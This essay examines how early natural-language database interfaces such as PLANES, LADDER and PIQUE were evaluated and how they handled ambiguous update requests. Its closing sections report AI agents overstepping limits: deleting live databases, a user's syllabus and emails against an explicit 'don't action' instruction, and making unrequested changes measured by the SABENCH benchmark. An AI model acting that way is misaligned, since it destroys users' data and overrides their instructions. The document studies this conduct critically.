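2. It compared this collection with stored patterns of complete questions. If the user had left out the period of time, PLANES would have taken it from the previous question.
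3. It turned the phrases into parts of a database query, interpreting each one separately.
4. It printed a restatement of the query and searched the database once the user had approved it.

This method worked for "NOR hours plane 3 August 72". NOR ("not operationally ready") hours are the hours for which an aircraft cannot perform any of its primary missions. But PLANES could not use one phrase to interpret another. It always took "hours" on its own to mean flight hours, which is correct in "How many hours did plane 3 fly in August?" but wrong in "How many hours was plane 3 NOR in August?"

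Waltz and colleagues did not expect many mistakes of this kind, because they had found only two ambiguous words in their subject, "wing" and "flight". They concluded that if PLANES found any interpretation of a request, it was very probably the right one. But in May 1976 they estimated that the system could answer at most 25% of a novice's questions, and their target was 90% without the user having to reword them.

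### Papers that showed only successes

Tennant complained that nobody could judge such systems from the published work. Of 42 papers on natural language at the main international AI conference in 1977, only four described any evaluation beyond a few examples of correct analysis. The other 38 gave no examples of language that a system had handled badly. The 1979 conference was little better. One of its few exceptions, a program that skimmed news stories, had understood about 10% of them, a low figure but one that later programs could try to beat.

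A typical paper described a program and then listed about 20 sentences that it had analysed correctly. It did not mention whether the sentences came from users or from the program's own developers. To show how little such a list reveals, Tennant mixed sentences that PLANES accepted with similar ones that it got wrong, and challenged his readers to tell them apart. Three pairs from his list give the idea:

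| Handled correctly | Handled incorrectly | Reason for the failure |
|---|---|---|
| How many NOR hours did plane 3 have in June '73 | How many hours did plane 3 have of NOR | "Hours" and "of NOR" had to be next to each other |
| What types of aircraft are there | What planes do you know about | PLANES had a prepared answer for the first wording only |
| How many maintenances were performed between May 1 and 7, 1970 | How many flights did plane 3 perform in May | PLANES took "perform" to refer to maintenance |

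PLANES also accepted a list of aircraft but not a list of dates, although it accepted a period between two dates.

LADDER was no easier to predict. It could give the distance between the ship PECOS and Honolulu, but not the distance between Honolulu and PECOS. It accepted "What is the distance from PECOS to Honolulu" and rejected the same question without "the". But it did not need "the" before "PECOS", so a user who concluded from the rejection that LADDER required complete grammatical sentences would have been wrong.

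Some of these faults, such as the missing "the", were simple bugs and easy to fix, but the problem with "hours of NOR" came from the way PLANES worked. Users could not tell from a failure which kind of fault had caused it. Watt had predicted that people would extrapolate from sentences that had worked, and these examples show how quickly a sensible extrapolation could fail. They are also firmer evidence than Petrick's check of SHRDLU, which relied on its author's opinion of what the program would do.

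Habits of speech made matters worse for some people. Tennant had earlier built a program called the Automatic Advisor, which answered questions about engineering courses. One user asked which courses "deal with" a subject. The program did not recognise the phrase and repeatedly asked him to reword his question, but he would not stop using the phrase. Tennant writes that the system was "totally unusable" for this user.

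### Fourteen pilots and seven problems

Tennant recruited students from the university's Aviation Institute who were a few weeks from qualifying as aircraft mechanics. All were pilots, with an average of 218 hours in the air. They read a short description of the data that PLANES held, but got no advice on phrasing questions and no information about how the database was organised.

Each user then worked on seven problems, in random order. Tennant set them as empty tables and graphs so that he would not suggest any wording. One was a blank chart of NOR hours by month for 1973, which the user had to fill in for plane 4. In preliminary tests, people who knew about aircraft had set the problems, and many were impossible because PLANES lacked the data. This time Tennant chose problems that he knew PLANES could handle well. An expert could have solved all seven with eight questions, but each user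 asked 28 on average.

They typed 429 requests in all. Tennant left out 27 that ran into bugs unrelated to language, such as a fault in closing files, and classified the other 402:

| Result | Share | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Handled properly | 68.4% | 275 |
| Handled improperly | 29.1% | 117 |
| Not interpreted | 2.5% | 10 |

PLANES therefore failed on about 127 requests. It found no interpretation for 10 of them and responded inappropriately to the other 117. It interpreted about 392 requests in all and got about 30% of them wrong, which is strong evidence against the builders' belief that any interpretation would probably be right.

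Some of these requests were unclear, and Tennant counted them against PLANES anyway. He reasoned that real users will type unclear requests, and that a system can always reply that it does not understand. PLANES also mishandled clear requests. When a user asked "What is the time taken for flight", referring to five days in June 1973, PLANES recognised only the first four words and printed the time of day. Another user asked what types of malfunction had occurred on one aircraft and received a list of every malfunction code in the system.

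The overall rate is hard to compare with the 78% that LUNAR achieved at its demonstration, where the organisers screened the questions. Success rates varied widely between users, from 39.1% to 89.4%, with the 14 users spread fairly evenly across that range. Tennant also counted how many new kinds of error each successive user revealed, hoping the number would fall, but the counts varied too much to show a trend. He suspected that new users would keep finding new errors even after programmers had fixed all the earlier ones.

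### Why the success rate did not track the work done

The users whose requests PLANES understood most often were not the ones who solved the most problems, because each request was counted separately. To chart the NOR hours for plane 4, one user typed "List the NOR hours in each month of 1973 for plane 4" and got all the figures at once. Another asked for January, then repeated the question for each of the other 11 months. The first user scored one success and the second scored 12 for the same chart.

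Suppose each user also typed eight other requests and PLANES understood half of them. The user who asked month by month would have a success rate of 80% (16 of 20), while the user who asked once would have a rate of 56% (5 of 9), despite doing the same work with fewer than half as many requests.

Users who completed the chart with one or two questions had overall success rates about 20% lower than those who used about 12. Several others lowered their scores by trying to avoid repeating questions. PLANES could not handle "How many NOR hours did plane 4 have for each month in 1973?" because it ignored the word "each" and would have added the months together. One user made eight attempts to get the figures with a single question before succeeding.

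A developer who relied on the success rate would therefore have preferred users to ask the simplest questions. Asking only simple questions defeats much of the purpose of using English, which lets people ask for something complicated in a few words.

Tennant also marked the users' solutions. Each problem was worth ten points, and one of the seven went unsolved. Wrong answers accounted for less than 10% of the points users lost. Users lost most of the rest because they ran out of time, or tried to get the data and knew they had failed.

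This finding is only partly reassuring about misinterpretation, because the empty tables showed users what a correct answer should look like. Someone who needs 12 monthly figures and gets one number can see that something is wrong. A manager with an open question and no table to fill in would be less likely to notice.

Users ran short of time because PLANES took an average of 68 seconds to respond on a computer it shared with other users. At that speed, 28 requests meant about 32 minutes of waiting in a session of one and a half to two hours. Waltz and colleagues had themselves said that users start to lose interest after waiting more than a minute. Users lost more than a minute with each failed wording, so it is not surprising that some settled for a clumsy question they knew would work.

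### How much to teach LADDER's users

In the Navy's test of LADDER, 13 users, all experienced in search and rescue, had to gather information for a simulated rescue mission. SRI International's *A Ladder User's Guide (Revised)* describes LADDER as accepting "a subset of natural language", and Miller, Hershman and Kelly decided to teach their users something about that subset.

A few days before the test, each user received a packet that explained the structure of the database, including the names of its files and fields. In the 90-minute training session that followed, users listened to a long explanation of LADDER's syntax, typed five questions word for word, and then wrote down questions for 39 requests for information. An expert criticised their questions and gave them five acceptable wordings for each request, or 195 in total.

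Tennant thought this training was excessive. He argued that the users already knew English, so the researchers should have tested how well LADDER handled the users' English instead of how well the users could learn LADDER's.

The researchers had anticipated this objection. They wrote that the result of a test without training was known in advance, because LADDER was too demanding in its syntax and vocabulary. More training would have produced more acceptable questions, so they chose a moderate amount that seemed realistic for the Navy. Tennant accepted their reasoning but preferred no training, because "moderate" could mean something different in every experiment, making the results impossible to compare.

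Both sides had valid arguments, because they wanted to know different things. The Navy trains its staff to use equipment, so it needed to know whether trained officers could work with LADDER. Tennant wanted to know whether people could use an English interface without training. The LADDER test cannot answer that question, and Tennant's test of PLANES doesn't show how well people would have done after 90 minutes of practice.

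Tennant's other complaint is harder to answer. The researchers lost the data for one user and discarded the data for two more who had made little or no progress, leaving ten users. But it is important that two out of 12 people could not use the system after training, and any success rate that excludes them is too high.

The researchers also gave their users the problems in written English. They made many of the problems wordy to discourage copying, but a user could type "Which of these ships has a doctor aboard?" almost word for word. Tennant avoided this by using tables and graphs. To their credit, the researchers published 76 requests that LADDER had rejected alongside 25 that it had accepted. Tennant knew of only one other publication that included such failures.

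### A person in place of the program

A test of a working system shows what people ask once they have started to adapt to it. The PLANES users who asked for each month separately also retyped the whole sentence every time. PLANES would have accepted "Feb" and "Mar" as follow-up questions, but nobody tried them. Some users also avoided pronouns and the word "and". They told Tennant they had assumed the system could not handle them.

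Tennant therefore ran a second test, in which a researcher took the place of PLANES. Users with the same background as the first group typed their requests at a terminal, and the researcher searched the database and typed the replies. Tennant called this "completeness testing", because it was meant to find out what users wanted from a system and whether the designers had provided for it.

In what researchers now call a Wizard of Oz test, a hidden person plays the role of the computer. Malhotra had used this method in *Design Criteria for a Knowledge-Based English Language System for Management* (1975) to study what managers would ask about an imaginary manufacturer of lead batteries. His users believed they were typing to a program. The developers of GUS, a 1977 dialogue system, also published a few lines from a simulation.

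Malhotra found that ten simple sentence types covered 78% of what his users typed, and another ten brought the total to 90%, according to Waltz and colleagues. A modest grammar could therefore handle most requests, but a user who typed 28 requests would still run into about three that it could not handle.

Some of Tennant's users continued to write cautiously, despite receiving intelligent replies throughout, because they thought they were talking to a computer. Tennant tried to avoid this by telling users that a person would be answering, so his test was not a true Wizard of Oz test, which depends on users not knowing this. He also kept users apart from the researcher who answered them, because users who were too friendly with the researcher tended to make small talk.

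The users had one problem to solve. Naval aircraft had spent 25% more hours out of service in 1971 than in the other years, and the users had to find out why. Tennant took the problem from a Navy report on how people used the database. The users' requests included many that had hardly appeared in the first test:

- They asked about the replies. One user wanted to know "What does NIL mean?" and another asked to see some data again.
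- They asked what the system could do, for instance whether they could get a summary of the year's maintenance jobs.
- They used vague expressions, such as "an off year" for the supply of parts.
- They explained their theories. One suggested that landings on aircraft carriers had made modifications necessary, and later asked the researcher for "any clues".

PLANES treated almost every input as a database query, so it would have misread many of these messages or failed to interpret them. The first test could not have revealed this, because users filling in a table have no reason to propose a theory. Better grammar alone would not have helped the user who wanted clues. Tennant had already concluded from tests of two systems, in *Experience with the Evaluation of Natural Language Question Answerers* (1979), that designers needed to extend conceptual coverage to meet users' expectations.

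The comparison between the two tests has a weakness, because Tennant changed two things at once. The second group had a person to talk to and a much more open problem, so nobody can tell how much each change contributed to the difference. He changed both because preliminary tests had shown that people with hard problems wasted a lot of time on requests that PLANES could not handle.

Telling users the truth also had a drawback, because people may ask a researcher for clues but never ask a computer for them, however capable it is. Malhotra's method shows what people ask of a machine whose abilities they underestimate, and Tennant's shows what they ask of a person. Their requests to a capable machine they were used to would probably fall somewhere in between.

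In a later paper on evaluation, Tennant accepted that users' adaptation to a system does not matter if the aim is only to show that the system is usable. People who use an interface every day can learn its limits, and only trials in workplaces could show how well they do so. Tennant was interested in people who had not learned the limits or had had time to forget them.

### What users wrongly expected

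Users both overestimated and underestimated what a system could do. After a success they expected too much, an error Androutsopoulos and colleagues call a "false positive expectation". Masque encouraged this error by handling "and" inconsistently, and PLANES did so by accepting "perform" in a question about maintenance and then misreading it in a question about flights.

After a failure, users expected too little of the system. They might assume it could not answer other questions that seemed equally hard, although it could. The PLANES users who avoided pronouns gave up on a feature without even trying it. A success rate does not count this kind of mistake, because users never type the request that would have worked. The mistake still wastes users' time, as it did for the people who typed the same sentence 12 times.

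The standard request to rephrase also kept users rewording requests that could never succeed. Tennant found it "painful to watch" people try one contorted version after another when the real problem was a misspelling or a subject the system did not cover. In the preliminary tests, users who wanted figures for two consecutive days naturally asked for "May 16 and 17". PLANES could not represent a list of dates, and people tried many variations before finding that "between May 16 and 17" worked. Tennant dropped such problems from the main test because they took up too much of each session.

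RENDEZVOUS partly solved this problem with a list of words that its programmers had chosen as signs that a request was outside its subject. If a user of its database of parts and suppliers mentioned managers, the system replied that it had no information about managers, so users could see that rewording would not help. The method worked only for words the programmers had anticipated, and it rejected the whole request if any of them appeared.

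Finally, Androutsopoulos and colleagues observe that users assumed the systems had common sense. For example, when someone asked the Automatic Advisor how many courses dealt with computers, it found one, because only one course had the word "computers" in its list of topics. Another 15 or 20 covered subjects such as computer graphics and numerical analysis. A human adviser would have included them without being asked, and a student who expected the same of the program would have concluded that the university taught almost no computing.

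PLANES once misled a user in a similar way with a correct total. The user asked how many flight hours planes 1 and 2 had in June, and PLANES replied "27". Plane 1 had flown all 27 hours and plane 2 none, which a person would probably have mentioned.

### Restatements in the database's terms

PLANES printed a restatement before it searched, so in principle users could have stopped many of its misinterpretations. In practice the restatements were hard to read. In 1976 they were still in code. After a question about the flight hours of plane 3 in January 1973, the conditions that PLANES printed for the user included these:

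```
((SUM (V TOTHRS)))
(AND (EQU (V ACTDATE) 301.) (EQU (V BUSER) 3.))
```

To check this, a user had to know that `TOTHRS` meant total flight hours, `BUSER` meant the aircraft's serial number and `301` meant January 1973. If PLANES had chosen the wrong month, the only sign would have been a different number.

By the time of Tennant's evaluation, PLANES restated requests in English, but it still built each restatement from the formal query and followed the query's structure closely. This made the restatements dependable, because little could go wrong between the user's approval and the search.

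PLANES's restatements of users' requests required them to understand how the database was organised, although the system was designed to spare them this and did not even let them refer to its files. Tennant suggests testing such restatements by typing them back into the system, but PLANES could not interpret its own.

The restatements therefore gave more protection to people who knew the database than to the people Waltz and colleagues had built PLANES for. Tennant's totals do not separate the misinterpretations that users caught at this stage from those they approved. But a student mechanic who had seen only a short description of the data had little to check a restatement against, and was probably inclined to approve it after waiting a minute for it to appear.

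### Predicting what a language model can do

Language models accept almost any wording, so the person who says "deal with" no longer has a problem. People still have to judge which tasks a model will do well, and they still generalise from what they have seen.

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected about 19,000 examples, across 79 kinds of task, of how a right or wrong answer to one question changed people's belief that the answerer would get another question right. People generalised in consistent ways, but the models' abilities did not match those generalisations. A more capable model could therefore do worse than a weaker one on the questions people chose to give it, especially when mistakes were serious, because people trusted it more and relied on it in more of the cases where it was wrong. This is the false positive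 expectation of the 1990s, except that a stronger system can make it worse.

The way a model writes also affects these judgements. *What large language models know and what people think they know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in which people overestimated the accuracy of models' answers when they read the models' usual explanations. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. Explanations that reflected the model's uncertainty narrowed the gap between people's confidence and the model's accuracy. Language models can therefore mislead users with readable prose, a different problem from the terse PLANES codes that told users too little.

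Developers now often test assistants with language models that play the user, reversing the Wizard of Oz test, in which a person plays the computer. These tests are cheap and easy to repeat, but they are useful only if the simulated users fail where real ones do.

In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025), Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 people descriptions of medical situations and asked them to work out what might be wrong and what to do. Some could consult a language model, and a control group used any other source they liked. Given the descriptions directly, the models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People who used the same models did so in less than 34.5% of cases, no better than the control group. Tests with simulated patients did not predict these failures.

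The models in that study, such as GPT-4o, are well behind those of late 2026, and newer ones may be better at drawing out what a person has left unsaid, so the study's percentages are a poor guide to current assistants. The gap between a model's score and its users' results is more likely to last, because part of it comes from the users. A real person may leave out an important symptom or fail to recognise the right suggestion among several. A simulated patient with the full description in its instructions is less likely to do either.

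Tennant's pilots showed the same gap on a smaller scale. The people PLANES understood best did not finish the most problems. A simulated user could have reproduced their questions, but would have been much less likely to type the same sentence 12 times, as a person might after wrongly deciding that the computer would not understand "Feb".

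## PIQUE, a program that chose the least disruptive way to change a database

PLANES and LADDER could only read their databases. PIQUE, a prototype that James Davidson and Jerrold Kaplan built at Stanford University in the early 1980s, also accepted requests to change the data. As with his earlier system, CO-OP, Kaplan was interested in users whose idea of a database differed from what it contained.

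Few interfaces of the time let users change the database, but ASK did. When a user told it that the home port of the ship Tokyo Maru was Hong Kong, it replaced the recorded port, Yokohama. When the user told it that the ship's cargo was coal, it added coal to the grain already on record, because it allowed a ship several cargoes but only one home port. This works if the database stores the fact that the user wants to change. Davidson and Kaplan were interested in what a program should do when the database doesn't store that fact.

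### Why changing data is harder than reading it

Davidson and Kaplan, in *Natural Language Access to Data Bases* (1983), use a small company database with two tables:

| Employee | Salary | Department |
|---|---|---|
| Adams | 30 | Inventory |
| White | 35 | Marketing |
| Brown | 25 | Sales |
| Smith | 25 | Sales |
| Pullum | 25 | Sales |

| Department | Manager |
|---|---|
| Sales | Jones |
| Marketing | Baker |
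| Inventory | Fisher |

A user asks for a list of the employees and their managers. The program finds each employee's department, looks up that department's manager, and prints five pairs of names. The user then types "Change Brown's manager from Jones to Baker."

The user has seen a list and wants one entry in it changed, so the request seems perfectly clear. But the database has no entry for Brown's manager. A program can make Baker his manager either by putting Baker in charge of Sales or by moving Brown to Marketing, which Baker already manages:

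| Employee | Manager before | After replacing the Sales manager | After moving Brown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adams | Fisher | Fisher | Fisher |
| White | Baker | Baker | Baker |
| Brown | Jones | **Baker** | **Baker** |
| Smith | Jones | **Baker** | Jones |
| Pullum | Jones | **Baker** | Jones |

In the paper's invented dialogue, a program that cannot choose sensibly between these options replaces the Sales manager and replies "Done." The user discovers the mistake only after asking for the average salary of Jones's employees and getting $0, then asking for a list of them and getting an empty one.

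Different correct ways of carrying out a requested change can leave the database in different states, some of them absurd. Questions don't have this problem, since every correct way of looking up Brown's manager gives the same answer. In Davidson and Kaplan's example, a user asks to change the teacher of a course from Smith to Jones. A program could do this by changing Smith's name to Jones, which might also give Jones Smith's salary.

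### The condition for an exact change

The list of employees and managers is the user's view, the simplified picture of the data that the user has formed. Davidson and Kaplan describe the problem with four symbols:

- *D* is the database as it stands.
- *F* is the view function, which turns the stored tables into the user's view. Here it combines the two tables and keeps only the names of the employees and managers.
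- *u* is the change the user requested, which applies to the view.
- *T*(*u*) is a translation of that request into a change to the stored tables.

An ideal translation satisfies

*F*(*T*(*u*)(*D*)) = *u*(*F*(*D*))

The right side is the list the user expects to see, with Baker's name beside Brown's and everything else as before. The left side is the list the user would get by asking again after the program had changed the stored tables. Moving Brown makes the two sides equal, but replacing the Sales manager does not, because Smith and Pullum also get a new manager.

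Translation is difficult because *F* discards information. Databases with different departments can produce the same list of employees and managers, so a program cannot work backwards from the list to a single database. A request may have several translations or none. Other requests, which Davidson and Kaplan call "pathological", can be carried out only with unwanted changes. PIQUE therefore also considered translations that literally did what the user asked but did not satisfy the equation.

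### From a request to a change

PIQUE handled a request in four phases.

PIQUE inferred the user's view from the user's questions. When a user asked for a list of employees with their managers, PIQUE had to go through the departments to find the answer, but it left departments out of the view because the user had not mentioned them. It also kept earlier views in case the user returned to a previous subject. If a request matched none of them, PIQUE based the view on the request itself. Davidson and Kaplan expected this method to underestimate what users knew, which would make the program "pedantic, rather than mysterious".

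**Generating candidates.** If a program may invent new records, there are infinitely many ways to give Brown a new manager. PIQUE considered only those that the user's wording suggested, much as CO-OP used the wording of a question to decide which beliefs to check. Suppose that a ship called Totor is in dock 12 in Naples and is the only ship there:

| Request | Changes that PIQUE would consider |
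|---|---|
| Change Totor to Pequod | Rename the ship |
| Change the ship in dock 12 to Pequod | Rename the ship, or move the Pequod into the dock |
| Change the ship in Naples to Pequod | Either of these, or move a dock containing the Pequod to Naples |

All three requests refer to the same ship, but each describes a different way of finding it. PIQUE assumed the user wanted the database changed so that the same search would find the Pequod.

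**Ranking them.** PIQUE preferred the candidates in this order:

1. Changes with no side effects on the user's current view.
2. Changes with side effects on that view.
3. Changes that went against a pragmatic guideline, such as that docks rarely move.
4. Changes that broke a semantic constraint, such as that two employees cannot have the same number. PIQUE never made these, but it kept them on the list so that it could explain why it had refused.

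PIQUE took its guidelines and constraints from the schema, the database's description of its own structure. Designers could already mark items in the schema as "static" if they seldom changed, so PIQUE needed no separate store of knowledge about docks or companies.

If one candidate ranked above the rest, PIQUE carried it out and told the user about any side effects. If the best candidates were equally good, it prompted the user to choose. If every candidate broke a constraint, it explained the problem. In one example, a user lists the staff of the Sales department and then tries to give Smith the employee number 103. PIQUE replies that the number belongs to Adams, who works in Inventory. Without the department, the user might wonder why Adams was not on the list.

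### Side effects that could happen

When PIQUE ranked the candidate changes, it considered the side effects each could have in any state of the database, not only the current one. Each employee belongs to one department, so moving Brown to another department can change only Brown's manager, while replacing a department's manager can affect everyone who works there. PIQUE could tell this from the schema without searching the data, so the ranking took no longer as the database grew.

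Kaplan and Davidson's *Interpreting Natural Language Database Updates* (1981) describes a pilot version that counted only the changes that would actually occur. The two methods can give different results. If Brown were the only person in Sales, replacing the Sales manager would affect nobody else, so the pilot would have rated the candidate updates equally and asked the user. The 1983 version would have moved Brown to Marketing without asking, because replacing the manager might have affected others if Sales had had more staff.

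Davidson and Kaplan preferred the later method because it made the program's behaviour consistent. The program would not handle the same request differently after someone else joined Sales. But when Brown is alone in Sales, the user may well mean that Baker has replaced Jones, so the pilot's question would have been worth asking.

### The nearest possible world

Davidson and Kaplan took the idea of minimal change from the philosopher David Lewis. In *Counterfactuals* (1973), Lewis argues that a sentence such as "If kangaroos had no tails, they would topple over" is true if kangaroos topple over in a world that differs from ours only as much as it must for them to have no tails. Kangaroos in that world do not use crutches, because that would be a needless further difference. Their tracks in the sand do change, because a kangaroo without a tail cannot leave a tail mark.

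PIQUE treated a request as a counterfactual statement plus an instruction to make it true. Given "Change Brown's manager from Jones to Baker", it worked out how the database would differ if Baker were Brown's manager. It treated the candidate results as possible worlds and used semantic constraints to exclude the inconsistent ones. It then used pragmatic guidelines and side effects to measure how far each remaining world was from the present database.

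The comparison is helpful, but Lewis's theory leaves the hardest part to the programmer. It depends on a judgement of how similar two worlds are overall, which Lewis did not reduce to a formula. PIQUE needed one, and its formula was based mainly on the part of the database that the user had just been discussing. Lewis can also allow several worlds to be equally near, because a sentence may be true in all of them, but a database has to end up in one state.

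PIQUE's vice-president example shows what happened when the ranking ended in a tie. In the example, a company's departments belong to divisions, and a division can have more than one vice president. Lasker runs division I, which contains Sales and Inventory. Kline and Hannan both run division II, which contains Marketing and Advertising. The user asks which vice presidents run which departments, then asks PIQUE to replace Lasker with Kline as the vice president in charge of Sales.

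| What PIQUE could do | Side effect it described to the user |
|---|---|
| Put Kline in charge of division I | Kline also replaces Lasker at Inventory |
| Move Sales to division II | Hannan also becomes a vice president in charge of Sales |

Neither candidate was clearly better, so PIQUE printed the two side effects and prompted the user to choose between them. If the user could not decide, PIQUE canceled the change.

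This is a better question than one about tables and links, because the user can answer it without knowing how the company has organised its data. But it leaves out the fact that the second option moves the whole Sales department into another division, so a user who doesn't mind Hannan's involvement would choose that option without being told.

### What the user's view left out

The same omission affects the paper's main example. Davidson and Kaplan demonstrate PIQUE on a fuller version of the company database, in which each department also has a location and a division. They enter the request about Brown again, and PIQUE decides to move him. It lists the effects of this change on the user's view as "None", and they comment that the result "accords with the user's wishes". According to their own tables, the two candidates would have changed the following:

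| | Replacing the Sales manager | Moving Brown |
|---|---|---|
| Brown's manager | Jones → Baker | Jones → Baker |
| Smith's and Pullum's manager | Jones → Baker | No change |
| Brown's department | No change | Sales → Marketing |
| Brown's location | No change | San Francisco → Los Angeles |
| Brown's division | No change | I → II |
| Brown's vice presidents | No change | Lasker → Kline and Hannan |

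PIQUE reported nothing because the user had asked only about employees and managers. The database now listed Brown with a different job in a different city, and the user had no reason to check.

Moving Brown may still have been the better guess, because the user named only Brown, which is some evidence that Smith and Pullum should keep their manager. A colleague asked to make the change would probably have guessed the same, but would also have said, "That puts him in Marketing, in Los Angeles. Is that right?" PIQUE could not ask this, because it described everything in terms of the user's view. This rule kept its explanations simple, but it also stopped the program from mentioning the facts most likely to change the user's mind.

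In another, worse example from the paper, the user asks where the employees are and then types "Move Adams from SD to LA". Adams works in Inventory, in San Diego. PIQUE could move the whole Inventory department to Los Angeles, but the schema marks a department's location as static, so it transfers Adams to Marketing, the only department in Los Angeles. Davidson and Kaplan write that PIQUE has fulfilled the request "exactly". But if the user meant that Adams had moved house, or was now doing the same job from the Los Angeles office, the database would list Adams in the wrong department. The database could not record an employee's location separately from the department's, so PIQUE's best reply might have been that it could not make the change.

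Suppose a user first asks for the employees with their managers and locations, and then asks PIQUE to change Brown's manager. Brown's location is now part of the view, so moving him to Los Angeles is a side effect by Davidson and Kaplan's definition. Replacing the Sales manager has side effects too, so PIQUE should ask the user. But their rule for predicting side effects depends only on which table is changed, and it treats any change to an employee's own record as safe in this view. Under that rule, PIQUE would again have moved Brown without a warning. Davidson's doctoral thesis distinguishes more kinds of side effect, so a later version may have caught this one.

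The example of the ships has a similar weakness. If the database already contains a ship called Pequod and names must be unique, PIQUE cannot rename Totor, so it moves the Pequod into the dock. If nobody has entered the Pequod yet, renaming Totor is the only option, and Davidson and Kaplan state that PIQUE would make an unlikely change if it had no alternative. A harbour clerk trying to record the Pequod as a new arrival would then have renamed Totor, and the database would list Totor's history under the Pequod's name. It would have been more useful to tell the clerk that the database contained no Pequod, as CO-OP did.

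### The limits Davidson and Kaplan admitted

Davidson and Kaplan evaluate PIQUE by discussing its design. They report no user trials and no count of correct and incorrect changes, so nobody knows how often it would have guessed correctly in an office.

They call PIQUE's linguistic coverage "quite limited". It handled relative clauses, the passive voice and words such as "and" only in simple cases, if at all. They write that expanding the grammar could fix this. PIQUE could replace and delete data, but the updates they list do not include adding a new record. Moving PIQUE to another database required a new grammar and a new schema, but the rest of the program could stay the same.

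Their main concession was that PIQUE ran "a definite risk" of taking inappropriate actions or overlooking better ones, because it had no information about companies beyond what the schema contained. A program with more knowledge of the subject would probably do better, but somebody would have to supply that knowledge for every new database. They also accepted that no program could infer every intention. A user who asks for Brown's manager to be changed might want the company to fire Brown and hire somebody else called Brown to work for Baker. In such cases, they wrote, the most a program can do is give enough feedback for the user to notice the error.

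I find that last point hard to reconcile with the rest of the design, because feedback limited to what the user has already seen won't show an error in Brown's department or location.

Few researchers took the problem further in the following years. A 1996 thesis, *A Principled Framework for Constructing Natural Language Interfaces To Temporal Databases*, does not cover requests to change a database and refers interested readers to Davidson and Kaplan's work.

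### Agents that changed more than they were asked to

AI agents now change files, calendars and databases for their users, and in several documented cases they have destroyed data nobody asked them to touch.

In July 2025, an agent made by the software company Replit deleted a live database during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change the system. It destroyed 1,206 records about executives and at least 1,196 about companies, according to an AI Incident Database entry cited in *SNARE* (2026). *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized* (Mallett, 2026) reports that the coding agent Cursor wiped a company's database in nine seconds. In November 2026, William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, warned others about using AI for mundane tasks. He had asked Claude to renumber some pages, and it deleted his current syllabus and a year of lecture notes,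 according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*. He recovered the files through Dropbox.

PIQUE could not change Brown's manager without changing something else, but the damage in these accidents was avoidable, since an agent can renumber pages without deleting lecture notes. A rule that favours the least disruptive change would have ruled out the deletion only if it counted files outside the user's view. PIQUE's rule did not count changes outside the view, so under it, if Baude had mentioned only the document he wanted renumbered, the loss of his other files would not have been a side effect.

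PIQUE could also work out what each candidate might change before it acted, because the schema described how the tables were connected. An agent that runs commands on a computer has no such description of everything a command may affect. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of 207 reported incidents and exploits, concludes that neither users nor agents can reliably recognise what an agent's actions will do to files. Overwriting and other writes made up 44% of the harmful operations, deletions 39%, and leaks of secrets the rest. In 42% of the reports, the harm reached beyond the agent's project.

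Some such accidents have causes other than misunderstanding. In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, asked the agent OpenClaw to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". It started deleting them anyway, and kept going when she told it from her phone to stop. The agent had followed the same rule for weeks on a small test inbox. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026), a commentator's account of the case, suggests that the rule was lost when the system condensed her much larger real inbox to fit the model's working memory. If so, a better method of choosing between interpretations would not have helped, because the model no longer had the instruction.

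When Yue asked the agent whether it remembered her instruction, it said that it did and that it had violated the instruction. This reply is weak evidence about why the agent did so, because a language model can write a plausible apology without any record of the goals behind its actions. SHRDLU drew its explanations from such a record.

*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026), a larger collection of 199 incidents involving agents, suggests that accidents of this kind matter in practice. In the 72 incidents that caused real harm, the harm came mostly from the agents' own decisions, whereas researchers have mostly demonstrated attacks in which hidden instructions take over an agent. Across all 199 incidents, agents went beyond their task in 27 and acted on the wrong target, such as the wrong file or recipient, in 25. The collection includes only incidents that somebody noticed and reported,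 so it does not show how often agents make unrequested changes.

### A benchmark for unrequested changes

In its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) illustrates the problem with an assistant that is asked to "clean up my desktop" and deletes all the files. The assistant has done what the user literally asked, as has a program that gives Brown a new manager by replacing the head of Sales. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI writes that it expects agents to fill in missing details themselves while carefully controlling side effects. To test whether they do, researchers have to decide what counts as a side effect.

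*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) introduces a benchmark called SABENCH, which has 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. For each task, its designers list the changes that the request authorises. A program then compares this list with the changes the agent made:

unrequested changes = changes made − (changes authorised + routine bookkeeping)

Marking an email as read after replying to it counts as bookkeeping. In one task, the user asks the agent to reply to a client's complaint about a software fault. Four of the 11 models tested sent the reply and also added a comment to an internal ticket about the same fault. They would have received full marks on a test that checked only for the reply.

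This definition is stricter than PIQUE's because it counts a change even if the user has never seen the data affected. It also requires the designers to decide in advance what each request authorises. For "Change Brown's manager from Jones to Baker", they would have to decide whether the user had authorised a new department for Brown, which is the question PIQUE was meant to answer. For ambiguous requests, SABENCH authorises nothing, so an agent passes only if it makes no changes before asking the user.

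Each model attempted every task once. Across all 2,211 runs, the models made at least one unrequested change in 15.2%. The rates ranged from 5.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9% for Qwen 3.5 Plus. Newer models have since appeared, so the ranking is dated.

The study emphasises that 12.8% of successful runs also included an unrequested change. That figure needs some care. An ambiguous task has no goal in SABENCH until the user has clarified it, so the scoring program counts every run on such a task as successful:

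| Requests | Runs counted as successful | With an unrequested change | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 1,477 | 60 | 4.1% |
| Ambiguous | 495 | 192 | 38.8% |
| All | 1,972 | 252 | 12.8% |

Agents rarely did anything extra when they completed a clear request. Most of the problem was that they guessed when a request was ambiguous, for example by forwarding one of two emails with the same subject. They did this in 38.8% of the ambiguous runs, although their instructions told them to ask instead. Coding agents may do extra things more often. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) reports that they modified unrelated files in up to 21.5% of runs on file-management tasks.

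People do not fully agree on what a request authorises either. Three volunteers judged 106 of the changes in SABENCH without knowing how the benchmark had classified them. They reached no majority for either yes or no on 28 of the changes, and their majority matched the benchmark on 72 of the other 78. Some users would welcome the comment on the internal ticket, for example, while others would regard it as interference.

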